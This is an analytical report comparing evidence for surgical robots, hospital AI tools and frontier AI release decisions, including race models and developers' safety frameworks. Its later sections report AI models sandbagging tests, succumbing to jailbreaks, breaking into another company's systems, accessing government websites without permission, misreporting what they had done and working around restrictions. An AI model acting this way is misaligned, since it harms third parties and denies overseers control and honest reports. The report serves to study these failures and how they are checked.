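NICE's *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures* (2025) sets out the terms for the first five systems. The manufacturers must confirm that they have agreements in place to collect the evidence, and report to NICE every year. NICE can change or withdraw its recommendation if they don't. After three years they must submit their results, and NICE will decide whether to recommend the systems for routine use. The evidence NICE wants includes data on learning curves, complications, quality of life, long-term outcomes and whether the robot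 replaces open or laparoscopic surgery.

Much was still unknown 25 years after the first robot arrived in the NHS. NICE's assessors examined 492 papers in full and selected the 20 most relevant studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. Thirteen of the 20 covered the da Vinci X and Xi, the most widely used models, while three of the other systems had one study each. Ten further studies, six of them randomised, also supported the conclusion that results were generally comparable with those of ordinary keyhole surgery.

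The assessors also found that the robot would increase costs over the first year in every scenario they tried. It could plausibly be worth the money in the longer term if each patient gained at least a tenth of a quality-adjusted life year, or 36.5 days in full health. Experts told NICE that such a gain was feasible, but there was little or no evidence on quality of life or survival to check their view.

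Three years is a short time to get that evidence. If hospitals operate at a steady rate, the average patient will have had only 18 months of follow-up by the end. That is long enough to observe complications and most of the learning curve, but too short to detect many cancer recurrences. The cervical cancer trial measured its main outcome at four and a half years.

NICE's leverage is also uncertain. Many hospitals already had robots in 2025, and it would be hard to make them give up machines they had bought and their surgeons had trained on. NICE seems to have anticipated this, since it told hospitals to consider, when negotiating the length of contracts, that its recommendation might change. It left out prostatectomy because using the robot was already established practice, so the robotic operation that had spread furthest without evidence faced no new conditions.

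The recommendation may still improve the evidence, even if it doesn't slow adoption. REINFORCE, one of the British studies that NICE hopes to draw on, is a stepped-wedge trial. In this design, hospitals start using a technology at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Every hospital eventually gets the robot, but the trial needs hospitals that haven't started using it, and there are fewer of those each year.

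Mastectomy is the clearest case of an FDA condition changing the evidence. A small randomised comparison with open surgery was completed before the robot was cleared for mastectomy. The FDA set no such condition for prostatectomy, and the first randomised comparison came fifteen years after clearance. The mastectomy condition had an effect only while it was in force, and some surgeons may have ignored it even then, since the FDA said in 2021 that it had heard allegations of studies without the required approval.

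### What stricter rules would have cost

Stricter rules would have delayed some benefits. Suppose the FDA had limited robotic prostatectomy to trials until 2007, when a trial started in 2001 could have reported results. American surgeons were removing about 57,000 prostates a year. By the higher estimates of the robot's share, about 72,000 men who had robotic surgery between 2003 and 2006 would have had open surgery instead. If each had stayed in hospital 1.7 days longer, as in the Brisbane trial, they would have spent roughly 120,000 extra days there. The true figure could be much lower, because hospital records from those years show far fewer keyhole operations.

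That is a significant but limited drawback. Judging by the Brisbane results, the men would have had the same urinary and sexual function, and hospitals could have bought robots after 2007 knowing more about what they were buying. For cervical cancer, waiting would have saved lives, judging by the American registry data.

Stricter rules might also have stopped the robot. Intuitive was a young company in 2000 with no other product, and investors might not have paid for a large six-year trial. The patients with rectal cancer who now seem to benefit from the robot would then never have had the chance. Nobody can say how likely this was. Intuitive later ran a randomised trial of mastectomy when the FDA required one, but by then it was selling machines worldwide.

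Surgeons also use the da Vinci for dozens of types of operation, and a trial of each with enough patients to measure survival would be impossible, especially for rare cancers. A regulator could instead ask for long-term trials only where the surgical method could plausibly affect whether a cancer returns, and accept short-term evidence for operations like gallbladder removal. The FDA came close to this policy with breast surgery, but then cleared the robot before the long-term results were in.

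## AI in hospitals: the closest comparison

Hospitals that bought surgical robots are now buying AI, under the same regulator and largely the same insurers. In April 2026, researchers Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg asked in *Nature Medicine* whether AI is improving healthcare. They answered that in many cases we don't know, according to *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (Isenegger, 2026).

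Wiens and Goldenberg complain that most studies test how accurate an algorithm is on old records or under tightly controlled conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. A program can read a chest scan correctly and still not help the patient, for instance if the doctor ignores the result or had already seen the problem. Wiens wants studies of what happens to patients when hospitals adopt AI, not a halt to adoption, according to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026).

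The complaint fits some kinds of AI better than others. Medical devices, software that writes doctors' notes, and tools that no regulator reviews have spread in different ways and have different evidence behind them.

### Devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, as the da Vinci did. About three quarters are for radiology, with uses such as measuring bone density on a scan or moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. The total covers devices that companies are allowed to sell, and hospitals may use many of them rarely or not at all.

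Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 and found registered trials for 34. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate measure in 28 of those trials, and a measure such as staff time in three. Only the other three had a main outcome that patients would care about directly, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

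Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's own summaries of the devices, so they would tend to miss any that started after clearance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 536 papers from 2025 alone that report prospective trials of AI for medical imaging, though many of those may concern software that isn't on the market. But even if there were ten times as many trials, they would cover only about 2% of devices.

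Many of these devices don't need an outcome trial. If software measures bone density as accurately as a radiologist, patients should do about as well with it. The case is different when software changes who gets treated. A program that finds more early cancers helps only the patients whose cancers would otherwise have harmed them. A trial that just counts cancers can't show how many such patients there are.

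Some recent trials test whether AI changes the care patients receive. Stanford HAI mentions NOTIFY-1, which tested whether doctors prescribed more cholesterol drugs after software had flagged early signs of heart disease on routine scans. Finding out whether fewer patients then have heart attacks would take a larger and longer trial.

### Software that writes the notes

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Stanford HAI reports that 63% of hospitals on Epic, a widely used American records system, had adopted one by 2025. The FDA doesn't generally review this kind of software.

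Even so, researchers have tested scribes in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using a scribe in one of three waves.

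Two other studies were not randomised. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues used difference-in-differences in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* to compare 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five academic centres. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* followed a pilot in one medical group.

| Study | Design | Change in time spent on notes |
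|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised, 238 doctors | 9.5% less with one scribe; 1.7% less with the other, not significant |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised start times, 66 clinicians | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Not randomised, 8,581 clinicians | 16 minutes less per eight hours of appointments |
| *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* | Pilot, frequent users only | 13.6 minutes less per day |

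These savings are modest, and much smaller than some hospitals have announced. Stanford HAI cites one hospital group that reported an 83% reduction in the effort of writing notes. Doctors also seem to overestimate the savings. In the pilot, most said they were saving hours a week on records outside clinic time, but computer logs showed a saving of little more than an hour on notes in a five-day week.

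An AI scribe may also shift work to other people. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which clinicians spent a little less time on documentation but produced longer notes, which someone then has to read. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low-certainty.

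The effect on exhaustion looks larger. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. However, they did not become significantly more fulfilled by their work, according to Consultant360. In an uncontrolled study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, so some of the improvement may come from their enthusiasm for it. A month or two is too short to tell whether that lasts.

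We know much less about how scribes affect patients. The UCLA doctors used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event, which is somewhat reassuring, but they also said that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. If a note leaves out a drug allergy, the harm may come months later, when another doctor relies on the note, and probably nobody would trace it to the software. A two-month trial would miss that harm, much as early studies of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer missed the recurrences. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the researchers want longer studies that measure the quality and cost of care.

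### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals also use software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. ICT&health cites a 2025 study, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, that found about 65% of American hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools. Only two thirds of those hospitals had checked the tools' accuracy, so more than a fifth of all American hospitals were using tools they had not checked.

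The best-known failure is a model that Epic built into its record system to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The model had not gone through FDA device review. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that more than half of American hospitals had deployed it. That figure may be too high, since only hospitals with Epic's record system could use the model, but it was certainly widespread.

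In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. The model did much worse than hospitals had expected from Epic's documentation, missing 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At those rates, the model would raise alerts for 180 patients, 23 of whom have sepsis, and miss the other 47 with sepsis. A nurse who answered every alert would find sepsis about one time in eight. Picking 180 patients at random would find about 13 of the 70, so the model was better than chance, but not by enough to justify so many interruptions. Doctors may also have already spotted some of the 23.

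Any hospital that used the model could have made this check from its own records. Sepsis shows up within days, so the hospital would not have had to wait years for the result, as it would with a cancer operation. The model spread without outside evidence mainly because nobody had to produce any, and because hospitals could switch it on in software they already owned, without the kind of decision needed to buy a $2 million robot.

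Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, and other sepsis models have had better results. According to Stanford HAI, hospitals using a system from Johns Hopkins University reported that deaths from sepsis fell by 18.7%. The University of California, San Diego, reported a 17% fall (1.9 percentage points) across 6,217 admissions with its own model. Neither figure comes from a randomised trial, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall. Still, both figures measure deaths, which most AI tools have not been shown to reduce, and they are a reason not to treat Epic's first model as typical.

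### Chatbots in the consulting room

Doctors have adopted generative AI, which produces text in response to requests, with even less outcome evidence. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* describes an American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors in March 2026, in which 72% used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35% for direct patient care. Yet Mesko reports that none of the devices the FDA had authorised by September used it.

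The doctors were not necessarily breaking any rule. A doctor may consult a chatbot as they would a textbook, and some software that supports decisions falls outside device regulation. Medical Economics' *Medicine is flying blind on AI* says that scheduling software and systems that handle insurers' approval of treatment also influence care without FDA oversight. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) says the FDA has signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software, which leaves more of the responsibility with developers and hospitals. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI.

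The case for using these models rests on how well they reason. Stanford HAI describes a test of OpenAI's o1 model on 76 real emergency cases. The model gave a correct or very close diagnosis 67 to 83% of the time, depending on how much information was available, and beat two experienced doctors at every stage. Developers have since released much stronger models. A doctor who refuses to consult one may well be making avoidable mistakes.

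But that evidence is about the model, and the doctor treating a patient may misread its answer, ignore it or trust it too much. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. The surgical robot's better instruments likewise helped rectal cancer patients only after surgeons had learned to use them.

### Why hospitals buy AI

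Money is the easiest motive to document. The University of California, San Francisco reports that doctors who adopted AI scribes billed for 5.8% more work a week, worth about $3,044 a year each at Medicare's rates. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate a smaller gain of $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the software spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

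Some of the extra billing at UCSF came from seeing more patients, but visits rose by only 2.8%, so the doctors must have billed about 3% more per visit. They may have started recording work they had always done but never charged for. The software may also have encouraged them to describe visits in ways that bring in more money. Insurers rejected their claims no more often than other doctors' claims. This shows that the notes met the insurers' standards, but not which explanation is right.

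Staffing is another motive. Hospitals that are short of doctors have good reason to want software that leaves their doctors less exhausted, and it could also help them compete for staff. After the Wisconsin trial, the researchers interviewed ten participants, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital removed the scribe. These ten used the software in most of their appointments and are not a representative sample, but surgeons' wishes also seem to have mattered in the spread of the robot.

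Rivalry for patients is harder to establish. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* gives keeping pace with competitors as a reason hospitals approve AI without evidence from patients. This is plausible, but the paper argues the point without measuring hospitals' motives. The nearest-neighbour test Li and colleagues used for robots would also work for AI scribes, and it would be more informative if it showed whether the neighbours then lost patients or doctors.

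The effect may be weaker than with robots. Patients could see a robot on a billboard and choose the hospital that had it, but few people will travel further for a hospital with better note-taking software. In the two-hospital game, a hospital that held out lost patients, whereas a hospital without the software mostly misses out on a saving. If each hospital buys the software because it pays for itself, both are better off and they aren't in an arms race.

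That could change if scribes raise what hospitals bill and insurers respond by paying less per visit. A hospital without a scribe would then lose income because other hospitals had adopted them. Competition for doctors could have a similar effect. For AI that patients do notice, such as a program that reads mammograms, advertising might work much as it did for robots.

### Is adoption really fast?

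Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 experts in several countries for *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* and describe adoption as slow and uneven. Hospitals often buy tools that meet every technical standard but go unused, because clinicians don't trust a prediction they can't explain or don't know who is liable if it is wrong. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* says that healthcare has lagged behind finance and defence in adopting AI.

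This conflicts less with the American figures than it seems. Ali and colleagues left out generative AI, which has spread fastest. The American surveys also tend to count a hospital as an adopter if anyone there uses the tool. In the UCLA trial, doctors given a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, 43% of the adopters whose use was known used a scribe for at least half of their notes.

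The 63% of Epic hospitals with an AI scribe is comparable to the share of hospitals that owned a robot, not to the robot's share of prostatectomies. Low use limits the harm an untested tool can do and gives researchers time to study it. Hospitals have less reason to press staff to use a scribe than a robot, because a software licence ties up less money.

### Software is easier to test

A hospital can test software in a trial by switching it on for some staff and not others. Lukac and colleagues published their results about a year after the first doctors started, whereas the Brisbane prostate trial took six years. The learning curve also seems to be short, since the benefit in Wisconsin showed little sign of changing during the trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) sets out methods for running such trials within routine care.

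Evidence on scribes also came sooner than it did for the robot. The first randomised results were published in the same year that adoption among Epic hospitals was 63%, so evidence on doctors' time and exhaustion probably lagged adoption by a year or two at most. The lag is still growing for patients' health, where the evidence has yet to arrive.

The trials may also have had less influence than their speed suggests. The registry entry for the UCLA trial, reproduced by Syfrah, shows that UCLA already expected to introduce one of the two scribes throughout its hospitals and clinics in spring 2025. The results could help UCLA choose between them, but it had apparently almost decided to buy one or the other.

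Software also changes faster than a surgical robot. Afshar and Baumann warn that the company can update a scribe without telling the hospital, so the version clinicians use in week 15 may differ from the one they used in week 2. Their team monitored for sudden changes in performance and found none. A hospital that doesn't keep monitoring performance can't be sure that last year's trial results still apply.

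Trials of patient outcomes need more people, but for some tools they look feasible. The San Diego figures imply that deaths fell from about 11.2% to 9.3% of sepsis patients. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 4,000 patients in each group to detect a difference of that size. It would need more if it randomised whole wards, which might be necessary because nurses look after several patients at once. A big hospital group could run a trial that large, and most of the deaths would occur within weeks.

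Developers have little reason to pay for such a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value an AI company by whether it has clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not patients do better with them. A company that runs a trial anyway risks finding that its product doesn't help, while its competitors keep selling theirs untested.

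## Release decisions at competing AI developers

Unlike a company that sells a sepsis alarm, the developer of a frontier model doesn't know whom a trial should follow, because people may use the same model to write software, ask about a rash or plan a burglary. Developers therefore decide whether to release a model mostly on evidence about the model itself, while watching what their rivals release.

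### What developers test before release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 after gathering the usual kinds of evidence, including tests of what the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, concluded that with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level of ability Critical, and Astra was the first model it had placed there.

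Behaviour tests measure what a model does. OpenAI's tests included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the company found that Astra kept within its authorised limits better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in this test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers also attacked Astra, and OpenAI published its results in a report called a system card.

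| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether the model could do serious harm | Whether anyone will use it that way |
| Behaviour tests | What the model does in the test situations | What it does in other situations, or over weeks of work |
| Outside evaluation | Whether independent testers find the same problems | Anything they lacked the time or access to try |
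| Published report | What the developer found and concluded | Whatever the developer left out |

A low score on a capability test is good evidence of safety if the testers got the model to do its best, because nobody can use a model for a cyberattack it can't carry out even with expert help. Surgeons' early measures, such as low blood loss, never gave that kind of assurance about cancer. A high score on a capability test doesn't give it either. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects that arguments for a model's safety may at first rely on what it can't do, and later on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about its tendencies. Astra was already too capable at cyberattacks for the first kind of argument.

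A refusal rate is a surrogate for the outcome that matters, which is how many people suffer attacks that the model made possible. If 8.5% of jailbreaks work and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries ten has a 59% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts probably aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so the real risk could be much lower, but we can't work it out from the refusal rate.

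Even a very large simulation can miss rare failures. Suppose that 54,000 simulated tasks had produced no serious failures. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/54,000, or one in 18,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model given ten million such tasks a day would fail seriously more than 500 times a day. The early studies of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer gave false reassurance in the same way, because they were too small to rule out the harm.

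Unlike a tumour examined by a pathologist, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, quoted by the news site Transformer, that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Developers can also train a model on the kinds of test it failed. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that a better score then doesn't necessarily mean the underlying problem has gone.

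Some harms hardly show up in pre-release tests. A safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that a model's power to persuade or manipulate people is difficult to evaluate before release. A model that changes its users' beliefs may do so slowly, over months of conversation.

### Why close rivals might take less care

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the standard formal argument about AI races. In its model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

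A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader's choice then follows in three steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to it.
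2. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up.
3. The runner-up will undercut the leader if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take full precautions if its lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e). Otherwise, its safety level is at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster, whereas the players in the two-hospital game only lost money.

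The number of teams matters because it affects the gap at the front. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Averaging over all possible leads gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 39% | 67% | 83% |
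| 10 | 58% | 82% | 91% |

These figures follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. This may matter for AI because developers publish test scores with almost every release.

The most doubtful assumption is that the winner takes everything. Several developers now sell similar models, and one that releases a month after the first still has customers. Safety can also help a product sell. But the assumption that precautions slow a team down has some support. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and says that stricter security has delayed the company's research.

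### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants recruited online race in pairs for points, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe.

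The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

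The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction, and the 60% and 90% groups barely differed.

The rules may explain part of this, since a single Unsafe choice was a good bet at every level of risk. In a nine-round game at the 90% level against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, runs a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

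Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from the second round on. The most robust result was that a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. Because the researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, even the stronger result needs to be replicated.

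These results are weak evidence about how companies behave. Everybody in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that having one made people less careful. The players risked only their own points, whereas a developer's mistakes can hurt other people. Players also saw each choice their rival made, while a developer usually sees a rival's release but not the safety work the rival skipped.

The tendency to copy a rival resembles a pattern among hospitals, which were more likely to get a surgical robot if their nearest neighbour had one. Both findings have other possible explanations, but they make it more plausible that how much risk an organisation takes depends partly on what it sees its rivals do.

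### What developers promise to do about rivals

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary.

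Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

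Anthropic kept some unconditional promises, such as maintaining its existing safeguards against users who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It turned stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix on competitors lists when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. The last row of the table shows what the appendix omits.

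| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
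| Competitors are close, and at least one may not have contained the risk | No commitment to delay |

The missing case is a developer with a small lead, which is what worries people most about a race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such a developer takes the least care. Anthropic partly addressed this gap in April, and in the current text it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. The company would still make that decision at the time, when the pressure to carry on would be greatest.

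Other developers had made similar exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year said that the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise had always been conditional. A footnote in the older policy allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if the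 real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

But they came to support the change overall, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it won't keep. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that would trigger burdensome measures or a pause. The new one requires regular risk reports, in which Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the report. Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

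Whether a pause by one developer would help depends on the competitors behind it. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.1 and a safety level of 0.2, could bind itself to full precautions, and its only rival believed it. The rival could then choose a safety level of almost 0.9 and still win, so the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to little more than 10%. If a third team was close behind the rival, however, those two would race each other and the pause might achieve little. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger when there are many close competitors, but the model also suggests why a firm promise can be more useful than a conditional one.

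### Models that developers held back in 2026

Some AI developers showed restraint in 2026, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the race argument, that no developer can risk waiting. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to selected companies because the model could find and potentially exploit security flaws, according to MacRumors (2026). The most detailed record of restraint comes from OpenAI, whose models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal tests that became public in July.

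On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, and it stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

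OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. That was long enough to add safeguards and run more tests, but too short to study what happened to the people affected.

At the end of September, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission.

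Beaumont describes the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October launch and would now concentrate on making later models safer. Jain told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking the user's permission.

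Giving up a nearly finished product is a real sacrifice, and few hospitals made a comparable one with their robots. One exception was the London surgeons who stopped offering fully robotic bladder surgery outside a trial. OpenAI has since said that its pause in training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

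OpenAI alone also chose the tests, set the standard, judged the result and made the decision. Barez welcomed the halt but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI was reacting to failures it could see within weeks, some of which threatened its own systems and reputation. We don't know whether it would hold back a model over a harm that was uncertain, slow to appear and borne by others.

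*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also said they feared executives would put profit first.

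The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't show how common these views are. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

### The argument for gradual release

Developers argue that some dangers appear only when people use a model, so a limited release produces evidence that no laboratory test can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. The company had let some staff use a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop and report back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get round it. Sometimes each step looked harmless and only the whole sequence was a problem. The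 company's tests before this internal release had missed such behaviour.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When the company recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

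The example is largely persuasive, because it would have been hard to invent a test for this behaviour before anyone had seen it, and a rule that banned all use until testing was complete would have left OpenAI relying on the old tests. However, a model doesn't necessarily misbehave in the same way when researchers recreate a situation, so a good result may be partly luck. OpenAI also graded its own failures.

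Surgeons can make a similar argument from REAL, the rectal cancer trial that depended on surgeons who had already practised with the robot. In both cases, the question is how many people have to be exposed. OpenAI found its problems by monitoring a small group of users inside the company, which supports starting with such a group much more strongly than it supports giving a model to everyone who pays for ChatGPT. IDEAL, the staged scheme for testing new operations, also separates early use in a small group from general use.

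Wide use also doesn't produce outcome evidence by itself, as the long wait for a prostate trial showed. A developer can count incidents, but to learn whether a model leaves people better or worse off, the developer needs to follow users and compare them with similar people who don't use it. A gradual release could make this easier if the developer randomly chose who got the model first. Releasing it first to the customers who pay most creates the same confounding that made early robot patients look healthier.

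### Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

Patients who have robotic surgery take the risk themselves and, at least in principle, agree to it. When an AI model helps somebody attack a company or acts outside its instructions, the victims may never have used it. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't choosing between AI models when OpenAI's broke into its systems. Competition is therefore a worse safeguard than it was in surgery, because the people harmed can't protect themselves by switching to another developer. A model can also do damage before its release, whereas a da Vinci surgical robot can't harm patients until a hospital uses it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

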